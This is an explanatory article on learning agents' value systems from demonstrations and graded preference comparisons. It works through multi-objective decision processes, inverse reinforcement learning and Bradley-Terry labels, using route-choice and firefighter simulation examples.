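# Learning Agents' Value Systems from Demonstrations and Preferences in Multi-Objective Decision Processes

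## Rewards, values and the learning problem

Value system learning is the machine learning problem of working out which values guide each agent and how much each value counts. The evidence is what agents do and people's judgements about behaviour. The agents may be people, or programs that act for people. The research concerns sequential decisions, in which each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Driving across a city is a standard example. The driver picks a road at each junction, and the finished route reflects some mixture of concern for speed, fuel and comfort. An observer might hope to recover that mixture from a month of such routes.

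The observer doesn't know what a word like "comfort" means on this particular road network, where it could stand for smooth surfaces, low speeds or few turns, or how much comfort matters to this driver relative to everything else the driver cares about. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the meaning of the values their grounding and the driver's weighting of them the driver's value system, and treat learning each as a separate task. They want to learn both because software agents that negotiate for people have to reach agreements those people can accept, and people weigh values differently. Engineers find it hard to specify by hand what a value means in a given domain, and value surveys need too much human moderation to scale well.

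The paper adapts two older families of learning methods, inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based reinforcement learning. Both infer a reward function, so this section starts by explaining rewards.

### Decision processes with one reward and with several

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of a sequential decision. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the reward function assigns a number to every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a road network, the states can be road segments and the actions the possible next segments. Transitions are then deterministic, because the driver always reaches the chosen segment.

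A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, such as one complete route. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, and many models use a discount factor $\gamma$ below one to shrink later rewards. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return. With one reward function, any two policies can be compared because the expected return of each is a single number.

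Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out the version with several objectives, the multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP). Only the reward changes. Each step now earns a vector of $d \geq 2$ numbers, one per objective, and the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is a vector as well:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\right]$$

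Here $\mathbf{r}_1$ is the reward vector for the first step, $\mathbf{r}_2$ the one for the second, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over starting states and over all the chance in the policy and the transitions. (The field calls $\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$ the "value" of the policy. The word is an unlucky one in this context, since it has nothing to do with values like safety or fairness, and "expected return" avoids the confusion.)

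Unlike numbers, vectors of expected returns are only partially ordered, because one policy may be faster and another cheaper, with neither better overall. A policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The expected returns of the policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, where improving on one objective means losing on another. If more of each objective is always better, choosing a policy off the front is a mistake for any user. Choosing among points on the front requires knowing how the user trades one objective against another.

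Linear scalarisation is the simplest way to supply it. Take a vector of weights $\mathbf{w}$, none of them negative and all together summing to one, and score each policy by the weighted sum

$$u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i V_i^{\pi}.$$

Each weight is how much one unit of its objective adds to the total. The sum turns the vector into a single number, so the MOMDP becomes an ordinary MDP and every method for ordinary MDPs applies.

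Some policies on the Pareto front are not optimal for any choice of weights. Suppose three policies have expected returns (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. But with weights that sum to one, the third policy always scores 4, while the better of the first two always scores at least 5. Hayes and colleagues call the set of policies that are optimal for some weights the convex hull, so the third policy lies outside it. Little is lost if the agent may randomise, because tossing a coin at the start to choose between the first two policies yields (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Hayes and colleagues point out that people will not always accept this; patients, for example, would probably object to a doctor who picked medicines at random.

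An engineer could avoid all this by writing one reward with suitable bonuses and penalties, then adjusting it until the behaviour looked right. Hayes and colleagues give several reasons against this practice, and the one most relevant to values is that a single reward makes an agent's choices harder to explain. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. A robot with a single reward could answer only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. A robot with separate objectives could answer that swerving would have reduced the danger to the vase to almost nothing but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner could then object that the 0.5 per cent is an overestimate, or that it is right but a risk that small was worth taking to save the vase. The first objection concerns how an objective is measured and the second how objectives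 are weighed, a distinction similar to the one between grounding and value system.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which produces behaviour from a given reward. The basic assumption is that the demonstrator, called the expert, follows a policy that is optimal for some reward function the learner cannot see. The learner looks for a reward function whose optimal policy reproduces the expert's behaviour.

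Usually, many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere passes trivially, because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Doubling all rewards also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identified this degeneracy as a key issue, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a current textbook, still introduces the problem as inherently ill-posed, with infinitely many rewards that could explain the same expert. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of an agent that has one state and three actions, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and always takes $a$. Any reward that ranks $a$ highest fits the observations, so they cannot show whether the agent prefers $b$ to $c$, no matter how many there are.

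Early work largely worked around the problem. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Under that assumption, a policy's expected return depends only on how much of each feature it collects on average. A learner whose average feature counts match the expert's therefore earns the same return as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function but will still perform nearly as well as the expert. This is enough for someone who wants a car to drive like its owner, but successful imitation is only weak evidence that the learner has identified what the owner cares about.

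Matching feature counts leaves a further choice open, because many different mixtures of paths give the same counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled it with a principle from statistics: among all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts, take the one with the greatest entropy, which is to say the most evenly spread one. Such a distribution favours no path for any reason beyond what the counts require. In an environment without chance it has the form

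$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \exp\left(\theta^{\top} \mathbf{f}_{\tau}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{f}_{\tau}$ holds the feature counts of trajectory $\tau$, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponential terms over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely. One extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

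The formula describes an expert who usually does well but sometimes slips, which suits real data better than strict optimality. To learn the weights, the algorithm picks some initial values, calculates how often an agent with those weights would visit each state, and adds up the features the agent would collect. It then compares these totals with the features in the demonstrations. The weight on motorway miles, for example, goes up if the expert drove more of them than the model predicts and down if the expert drove fewer. The adjustment repeats until the counts agree. This is gradient ascent on the likelihood of the demonstrations, since the gradient is the difference between observed and expected feature counts. A large map has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate the visit frequencies with one pass backwards from the destination and one pass forwards from the start.

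The distribution covers whole paths rather than single turns, which makes a practical difference. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities junction by junction splits evenly at the first fork, so it gives the separate path a probability of one half and the other two one quarter each, although the driver has no reason to prefer any of them. A learner using the second model could mistake an effect of the street layout for the driver's preference.

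Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They modelled the area as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments and described each path by 22 counts: miles on each type of road, miles at each speed level and number of lanes, and turns of each kind. After training, the model predicted the routes of 7,403 unseen trips from only the start and the destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route. The learned weights therefore captured something beyond travel time, though not much. The test measured only how well the model predicted routes, not whether the learned weights were correct, because the drivers' true weights were unknown. The study also fitted a single set of weights to all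 25 drivers.

Random environments need more care because an agent cannot control every outcome of its actions. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that holds when randomness has little effect on behaviour. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles randomness properly by letting each action depend only on what the agent could know at that moment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described this variant as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

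### Inferring a reward from comparisons

The agent with three actions never shows how it ranks the two it does not take, but one could ask. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) learns a reward function or a policy from comparisons in which a person states which of two trajectories is better. Neither trajectory has to be optimal or even good, so the comparisons can reveal parts of a ranking that competent behaviour never shows.

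Turning such answers into a reward takes a model of how people answer. Most methods use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers $\tau$ to $\tau'$ as

$$P(\tau \succ \tau') = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{\exp R(\tau) + \exp R(\tau')} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(R(\tau) - R(\tau'))\right)}.$$

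The probability that a person prefers one path to another depends only on the difference between the paths' rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal, about 0.73 when the first path's reward is higher by 1, and about 0.95 when it is higher by 3, so the formula implies that people make fewer mistakes as the difference grows. The maximum-entropy distribution over paths reduces to this formula when only two paths are possible.

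The program learns by choosing the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. This function is now often a neural network that takes one step at a time as input. The program adds up the network's outputs along each trajectory, puts the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula, and adjusts the network whenever the predicted probability differs from the person's answer. It thus learns a reward for single steps from people's judgments of whole trajectories.

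Comparisons take human labour to collect, whereas a navigation company gets routes free from drivers who have to drive anyway. Comparisons also do not fully determine the rewards. Adding the same constant to the reward of every trajectory leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and yes-or-no answers are a poor guide to how much better one trajectory is than another. The size of these differences matters a good deal when several values are added together.

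### From rewards to values

A reward learned in either way is one number per step. A program using it may reproduce a driver's routes perfectly, even though nothing connects that number to sustainability or any other value a person could name. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues criticise most earlier work on learning from human behaviour because its alignment with human wishes is implicit and it doesn't produce a representation of any particular value.

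Learning values first requires a definition of what a value is. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's definition, in which values are beliefs about desirable ends or conduct that hold across situations, guide people's choices and are ordered by importance. This definition is too general to program directly. Montes and colleagues propose that designers ground each value in goals that a program can check in its own environment, and that the check should return a degree of satisfaction, because moral questions rarely have a yes-or-no answer.

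They also argue against learning values from examples. A collection of approved and disapproved acts leaves the aim behind each act implicit, so the designers may not know what goal the system has learned. Examples are also hard to label, because a single act can promote one value and violate another, to varying degrees. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn from examples in a way that weakens both objections. They learn a separate function for each value, which a person can at least test on its own, and the experts who supply the examples compare trajectories with respect to one value at a time. The first objection still partly applies when the function is a large neural network, because a person can test such a function without understanding it.

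Their formal definitions begin with a set of value labels $V = \{v_1, \ldots, v_m\}$. A label is only a name, such as "efficiency". It acquires a meaning in a given environment through an alignment function $\mathcal{A}_{v_i}$, which assigns to each trajectory a number for how far it promotes the value; a higher number means that the trajectory promotes it more. The grounding function collects the alignment functions of all the values into a vector:

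$$G_V(\tau) = \left(\mathcal{A}_{v_1}(\tau), \ldots, \mathcal{A}_{v_m}(\tau)\right).$$

Two car routes between the same places can be compared on two values, efficiency and sustainability. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measure efficiency by travel time and sustainability by fuel consumption, negating both so that numbers closer to zero are better. The route through the city centre is short but congested, and its grounding is (−1.8, −2.0). The highway takes slightly longer but uses much less fuel, and its grounding is (−2.1, −1.2). The city route is therefore better on efficiency and the highway on sustainability, whoever is driving.

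The driver comes in with the value system, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues define as a weak order over trajectories, built on the grounding function. A weak order is a ranking that covers every pair and allows ties. The value system of agent $j$ is thus the ranking itself, not a list of priorities and not a set of numbers. To calculate with it one needs a value system function, which combines the separate alignments into one score,

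$$\mathcal{A}_{f_j, G_V}(\tau) = f_j\left(\mathcal{A}_{v_1}(\tau), \ldots, \mathcal{A}_{v_m}(\tau)\right),$$

in such a way that trajectories the agent ranks higher get higher scores. Many functions represent the same ranking, and the definitions count all of them as equivalent. This makes the learner's job easier. It does not have to find the formula in the driver's head, if there is one, but only some formula that puts the routes in the same order.

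The model is consequentialist. It evaluates trajectories by how much they promote each value, and does not represent duties or virtues as such. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesise that it can reproduce the results of human deliberation closely enough to be useful, but leave testing this on real people to future work. They do not suggest that people reason like the model, and they cite psychological accounts in which most moral judgement is quick and intuitive.

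A Markov value decision process is a tuple $(S, A, T, V, \mathbf{R}_V)$ with states, actions and transitions as before, the set of value labels $V$, and a vector $\mathbf{R}_V = (R_{v_1}, \ldots, R_{v_m})$ of reward functions, one per value. It is a MOMDP whose objectives are values. The transitions represent social norms, which have no component of their own. For example, an action that breaks a rule may lead, with some probability, to a state in which the agent has been caught and punished.

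### Two tasks and five assumptions

The problem has two parts. Value grounding learning uses experts' judgements about which trajectories better promote a given value to learn a reward function for that value, and is repeated for each value. Value system identification uses the resulting reward vector and one agent's observed trajectories to learn the function that combines the values as this agent does. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a preference-based method for the grounding and maximum-entropy IRL for the value systems. An alignment function has to be right about poor trajectories as well as good ones, because a route that is excellent for comfort may be terrible for fuel. Comparisons suit the grounding because, unlike demonstrations, they cover poor trajectories. Much less remains to be learned for the value system, so ordinary behaviour may be enough. Because the two tasks are separate,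 a designer could also take the grounding from a questionnaire and still learn the value systems from behaviour.

The learning problem rests on two assumptions about values. The first is that the list of value labels that matter in the domain is given, so the learner never has to discover that drivers also care about, say, scenery. The second is that all agents understand the labels in roughly the same way, so one grounding function can serve everybody. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that the second assumption can fail. For example, fairness may mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another. They think the assumption is reasonable in fields such as medicine, where professionals largely agree on what values like autonomy and beneficence mean. Montes and colleagues would instead allow each agent its own understanding of a value. A shared grounding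 makes agents' weights comparable, so if two drivers have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on comfort, both numbers refer to the same thing. If the drivers understand comfort differently, the learner will wrongly record this as a disagreement about how much comfort matters.

The other three assumptions give the problem its mathematical shape.

**Alignment adds up over steps.** The alignment of a trajectory with a value is the sum of that value's rewards along the way:

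$$\mathcal{A}_{v_i}(\tau) = \sum_{t} R_{v_i}(s_t, a_t).$$

A trip's fuel consumption is the sum of the consumption on each road segment, but comfort may not add up in this way. If a passenger judges a journey by its worst moment, no reward that depends only on the current segment and the next turn can reproduce that judgement exactly.

**Values combine by a weighted sum.** The value system function applies linear scalarisation to the alignments instead of the objectives, $f_j(x_1, \ldots, x_m) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where the coefficients $w_i$ are the agent's value weights. Rescaling the weights to sum to one does not change the ranking, so (2, 1) produces the same ranking as (2/3, 1/3). A weight can be zero, which means the agent is indifferent to that value, but it cannot be negative, so the model excludes an agent who wants to see a value harmed.

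**Agents choose by their values.** Each agent looks for the trajectories that its own value system ranks highest, and other considerations count only in a tie. This is stronger than the usual optimality assumption of IRL, because the agent must pursue its goals well and also care about nothing except the listed values. Real drivers are also influenced by errands, habits and moods, and some are new in town and don't know the roads. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* addresses agents that are still learning how to act, and calls the assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation when people are in that position. If a newcomer misses the fast road because she doesn't know it exists, a standard IRL method would infer that she doesn't mind being late.

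The first two of these three assumptions together have a convenient consequence. Write out the weighted sum for a whole trajectory and change the order of summation:

$$\sum_i w_i \mathcal{A}_{v_i}(\tau) = \sum_i w_i \sum_t R_{v_i}(s_t, a_t) = \sum_t \left( \sum_i w_i R_{v_i}(s_t, a_t) \right).$$

The expression in the last brackets is a reward for a single step, $R_j(s_t, a_t)$. Agent $j$ then behaves like an agent in an ordinary MDP with the single reward $R_j$, so methods for ordinary MDPs, including IRL, apply without change. If the combination rule were not linear, the rearrangement would fail, and a route's score would no longer split into scores for its segments.

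The result also fits the older work on IRL. Ziebart and colleagues looked for weights $\theta$ on road features such as lanes and turns. Value system identification looks for weights $w$ on value rewards such as fuel and comfort, which the algorithm treats as another set of features. However, we can learn something about a person from a weight on sustainability that we can't learn from a weight on hard left turns. The search is also far smaller than a search for an arbitrary reward function over thousands of states. The learner needs only $m$ weights that sum to one, so with three values it has two free numbers to find. A reward of zero everywhere is no longer a candidate, unless the value rewards themselves are all zero. Some ambiguity remains. For instance, when two values rise and fall together on the same roads, weight can move between them without changing a route.

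### A choice between two routes

Suppose a driver counts efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, with weights (2, 1). The totals for the two routes are then as follows.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4 |

The highway wins, −5.4 against −5.6. Efficiency is the driver's most important value, and the driver picks the less efficient route. (Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name the wrong route in their sentence on this point, though the formula beside it is correct: on efficiency alone, the city route comes first.)

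This is rational because the highway loses 0.3 on efficiency and gains 0.8 on sustainability. Doubling the loss gives 0.6, which is still less than the gain. The driver takes the highway as long as the weight on efficiency is less than 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, times the weight on sustainability. At three times the weight, the driver chooses the city, which scores −7.4 compared with −7.5 for the highway.

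Under a strict ranking of values, also called a lexicographic order, the agent compares the routes on its top value first and considers the next value only if there is a tie. A driver who ranked efficiency strictly above sustainability would take the city route here, and would still take it if the highway were only one second slower and used no fuel. Several earlier models of value-based choice assume such a hierarchy, and Schwartz's phrase about values "ordered by relative importance" can suggest one. A weighted sum instead sets a rate of exchange between values, so a large enough gain on a minor value always makes up for a given loss on a major one, as long as the minor value has some weight. For a fixed, finite set of routes, sufficiently lopsided weights can reproduce a strict ranking, but a new route with a small enough loss on the major value and a large enough gain on the minor one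 would break the match. It is debatable whether all values should be exchangeable in this way, and prohibitions may well be an exception.

The example also shows that a single observation only loosely constrains the driver's weights. An observer who knows the groundings and sees the driver take the highway can conclude that the weight on efficiency is at least zero and below 8/11 (about 0.73), when the weights are normalized to sum to one. Choices between other pairs of routes with different trade-offs would narrow this range.

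The weights can be interpreted only in relation to the units of the grounding, a point on which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues urge caution. If we measure fuel in a unit twice as large, the sustainability figures shrink to −1.0 and −0.6, but each value still ranks the two routes in the same order. With the weights left at (2, 1), however, the city route now scores −4.6 and the highway −4.8, so the driver appears to prefer the city. To restore the original choice, we have to double the weight on sustainability. The weights therefore depend on the units used for time and fuel as much as on the driver's priorities. A learned grounding can rank every route correctly for each value and still predict the wrong choice if it gets the relative sizes of the differences wrong.

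## Learning what values mean in a firefighter simulation

Researchers can check in a simulation whether a program gets those relative sizes right, because they know the correct answer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their grounding method in two simulated environments, a fire in a high-rise building and a road network. They wrote the true reward for each value, trained a program on labels derived from those rewards, and compared the rewards it learned with the true ones.

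### The simulated fire

One firefighter works in the building, and each run lasts up to 50 actions. Five features describe the situation: the intensity of the fire (five levels, from none to severe), how crowded the area is (0 to 4), whether the equipment is ready, whether the firefighter's knowledge of the building is poor or good, and the firefighter's health (four levels, the lowest being incapacitated). Together they allow 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. (In their accepted manuscript, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave 1,200 states and seven actions, apparently from a version with several floors and moves between them. In print the figures are 400 and five.)

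The firefighter can evacuate occupants, contain the fire, suppress it aggressively, prepare equipment or update their knowledge of the building. Containment lowers the fire by one level. Aggressive suppression lowers it by two, but also lowers health by one level if the fire is high or severe and either the equipment isn't ready or knowledge of the building is poor. Once reduced, the fire doesn't grow again, which makes it easier to fight than a real one.

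The two values are professionalism, which means following good firefighting practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. Every action earns a reward between −1 and 1 for each value. In the evacuation figures below, fire severity ranges from 0 (no fire) to 4 (severe).

| Action | Situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | Low fire, poor knowledge | 0.8 | 1.0 |
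| Evacuate occupants | Severe fire, poor knowledge | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Contain fire | Any fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress aggressively | Equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Suppress aggressively | Equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Update knowledge | Poor knowledge | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Any action | Pointless, or leaves the firefighter incapacitated | −1.0 | −1.0 |

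The values conflict most clearly when a severe fire has trapped people. Suppose the firefighter is in perfect health but knows the building poorly and has no equipment ready. Going by the immediate reward alone, the firefighter should evacuate the people if professionalism has less than 4/7 (about 0.57) of the total weight, contain the fire if it has between 4/7 and 7/9 (about 0.78), and update their knowledge if it has more. Firefighters with different weights will therefore act differently. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) later studied whole groups of agents.

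These rewards are hard to learn because they depend on combinations of circumstances. For example, preparing equipment earns 0.5 on professionalism the first time and −1 the second, so a single fixed score for the action can't be correct both times.

One of the rules appears to be a mistake. It sets the professionalism of an evacuation at 1 minus 0.2 times the fire level minus 0.1 times the knowledge level, where good knowledge counts as 1. A firefighter who knows the building therefore earns slightly less for professionalism than one who doesn't, although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that poor knowledge makes an evacuation unprofessional. This doesn't harm the experiment, which tests whether the program can recover the rewards behind the labels. But a program that learned this rule exactly would get a perfect score, so the experiment can't test whether the rewards capture what firefighters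 mean by professionalism.

### Why the program learns from comparisons

Applying inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations by a perfectly professional firefighter would not be enough to teach a program professionalism, because different rewards can fit the same behaviour. For example, the agent with one state and three actions always takes $a$. Rewards of (1, 0.9, 0) for $a$, $b$ and $c$ fit its behaviour, but so do rewards of (1, 0, 0.9), which rank $b$ and $c$ in the opposite order.

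A grounding has to serve agents who also care about other things, so the difference between the two sets of rewards matters unless the goal is only to imitate this agent. Suppose a second value gives the three actions 0, 0.8 and 0.8, and an agent weighs the two values equally. Under the first set of rewards, the sums are 1, 1.7 and 0.8, so the agent should take $b$. Under the second set, the sums are 1, 0.8 and 1.7, so the agent should take $c$. Agents who balance several values often choose an option that is second best on each, and the behaviour of an expert who pursues only one value contains the least information about those options.

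Comparisons can supply that information, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use them for the grounding. However, a plain "$b$ is better" does not show how much better $b$ is.

### Why a ranking for each value is not enough

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require the learned grounding to be equivalent to the true one, but not identical. Two groundings are equivalent if they rank every pair of trajectories the same way, including ties, under every weighted sum of the values. The condition covers all weights because the program learns the grounding before it knows anything about the agents' weights.

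Ranking the options correctly on each value separately isn't enough to meet this condition. Changing the unit of fuel reversed the driver's choice between the two car routes, and an error in a learned grounding can do the same. If the program learns sustainability scores that are a tenth of their true size, it still ranks the routes correctly on each value, but the totals for the driver with weights (2, 1) are now as follows.

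| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability, divided by ten | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −0.20 | 2 × (−1.8) − 0.20 = −3.80 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −0.12 | 2 × (−2.1) − 0.12 = −4.32 |

The driver who took the highway now seems to prefer the city. With the true scores, a driver prefers the highway as long as efficiency has less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. The shrunken scores lower that limit to 0.08/0.3, or about 0.27. A program with the wrong scale would make the same mistake about every driver whose ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight lies between the two limits.

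If the program then fitted the weights to the driver's own routes, the weight on sustainability would become ten times as large, and the predicted routes would be right again. But anyone reading the weights as (2, 10) would wrongly conclude that the driver cares five times as much about sustainability as about efficiency. The scale therefore matters most to people who want to interpret the weights or who take them from another source, such as a questionnaire.

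### Graded labels and the training procedure

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues solve the problem by asking for more than a yes or no. Each training example consists of two trajectories, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and a label $y$ between 0 and 1 that states how much better $\tau$ promotes a given value $v$:

$$y = \frac{\exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau)}{\exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau) + \exp \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau')}.$$

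This is the Bradley-Terry formula, but the number is now the expert's answer itself and not the probability of an answer. A label of 0.5 means that the trajectories are equally good, and a label near 1 means that $\tau$ is far better. Solving the formula for the alignments gives

$$\log\frac{y}{1-y} = \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau) - \mathcal{A}_{v}(\tau'),$$

so a single exact label contains the exact difference between two trajectories. On sustainability, for instance, the city route compared with the highway gets a label of 0.31. If we divide the scores by ten, the label becomes 0.48. A yes-or-no answer would be "highway" both times.

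The program trains one neural network per value. It starts with arbitrary parameters and repeats the same few steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled pairs.
2. Let the network assign a reward to every step of both trajectories, and add these up to get the returns $\hat{R}(\tau)$ and $\hat{R}(\tau')$.
3. Put the two returns into the Bradley-Terry formula to get a predicted label $p$.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the average of the cross-entropy loss, $-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$.

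For any given label, the loss is smallest when $p = y$. Its slope with respect to the predicted difference in returns is simply $p - y$, so if the network predicts 0.9 where the label is 0.6, training pushes the two returns closer together. (The update in the printed pseudo-code lacks the minus sign of the loss. Followed literally, it would make the predictions worse at every step, so the reported results can't have come from it.)

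For the firefighters, the network takes the five features and the action as input, each coded as a set of yes-or-no values. It has three hidden layers of 50, 100 and 50 units, and a hyperbolic tangent at the end keeps the output between −1 and 1. For the roads, a single layer with three weights is enough.

### What exact labels determine

Three propositions connect this procedure to the equivalence condition. The proofs are short.

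**Proposition 1** states that training to the minimum of the loss recovers every return up to one constant. It assumes that the network is able to represent the true reward, and that a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories in the data. Since the true reward would predict every label exactly, the minimum is reached only when $p = y$ for every pair. The predicted and true differences are then equal, $\hat{R}(\tau) - \hat{R}(\tau') = R(\tau) - R(\tau')$, which we can rearrange as

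$$\hat{R}(\tau) - R(\tau) = \hat{R}(\tau') - R(\tau').$$

The network's error is therefore the same for both members of a pair. If another pair contains $\tau'$ and $\tau''$, the error is the same for $\tau''$ too. Continuing along the chain of pairs shows that the error is the same constant $C$ across the whole dataset.

This argument fails without the chain. Suppose experts compare airport routes with each other and station routes with each other, but never an airport route with a station route. The program could then place all the airport routes far above all the station routes without contradicting any label. The proposition also covers only the totals of trajectories in the data, so it guarantees nothing about a new route.

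**Proposition 2** concerns several values at once. Let $\mathbf{R}(\tau)$ be the vector of true returns and $\hat{\mathbf{R}}(\tau)$ the vector of learned ones. The groundings are equivalent if

$$\mathbf{R}(\tau) = b\,\hat{\mathbf{R}}(\tau) + \mathbf{K}$$

for all trajectories, where $b$ is one positive number shared by all the values and $\mathbf{K}$ contains a constant for each value. To see why, take any weights $\mathbf{w}$ and subtract the weighted totals of two trajectories. The constants cancel, which leaves

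$$\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}(\tau) - \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{R}(\tau') = b\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{R}}(\tau) - \mathbf{w}^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{R}}(\tau')\right).$$

Because $b$ is positive, both sides have the same sign, so the two groundings rank the trajectories the same way. Proposition 1 establishes the condition needed here, with $b = 1$, because exact labels fix the differences for every value in the units of the true rewards.

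A different constant can be added to each value's scores, but the scores for all values must be scaled by the same factor. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a close parallel for language models, where a developer has to trade better answers to one prompt against worse answers to another. Two scoring functions rank all possible models identically if and only if they differ by one positive factor common to all prompts, plus a constant that may vary from prompt to prompt. A common factor is likewise necessary for values wherever two trajectories present a real conflict, because some choice of weights makes the trajectories equal under the true scores, and any mismatch of scale turns that tie into a preference.

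**Proposition 3** extends the guarantee to unseen trajectories when the reward is a weighted sum of $p$ known features. In the best case, $p + 1$ trajectories are enough. Let $\mathbf{F}_k$ hold the feature totals of trajectory $k$, and let $\mathbf{d}$ be the difference between the learned and the true feature weights. By Proposition 1, all the returns are off by the same constant, so

$$\mathbf{d}^{\top}\mathbf{F}_k - C = 0 \quad \text{for } k = 1, \ldots, p+1.$$

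These are $p+1$ linear equations with $p+1$ unknowns (the $p$ entries of $\mathbf{d}$ and the constant $C$). If the trajectories differ enough to make the equations independent, the only solution sets every unknown to zero. The learned weights then equal the true ones, and the program can score any trajectory correctly. On the road network, with three features, four well-chosen routes and a chain of three exact comparisons would be enough.

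The complicated reward rules are only one reason this result doesn't apply to the firefighter simulation. Another is that the equations can't be independent if every run has 50 steps. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every step then raises every return by 5, and comparing runs can't reveal the change.

### Yes-or-no answers and human ratings

A simulation can easily produce exact graded labels, but few experts could compare two ways of fighting a fire and say that the first is 0.57 more professional. Long trajectories can also require distinctions too fine for a person to make. For example, a difference of 10 between two returns gives a label of 0.99995, while a difference of 12 gives 0.999994.

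People find it much easier to say which of two trajectories is better. But if they never make mistakes, their answers reveal only the order of the trajectories, and no amount of data will determine the scale of the rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example where this is a problem even with a single reward. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to lose 10 or win an unknown amount. Someone who compares the three outcomes without error will rank the win first and the loss last whether the win is worth 5 or 20, so the comparisons can't show whether the risky action is better on average, which it is at 20 but not at 5.

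Surprisingly, people's mistakes help reveal the reward, because people err more often when the difference in reward is small, so the frequency of their errors measures the difference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if people err exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, unlimited comparisons between trajectories and parts of trajectories determine the reward of every possible step, including its scale. For example, an expert who calls the highway more sustainable 69 times out of 100 reveals a difference of 0.8, the same difference that a label of 0.31 would reveal.

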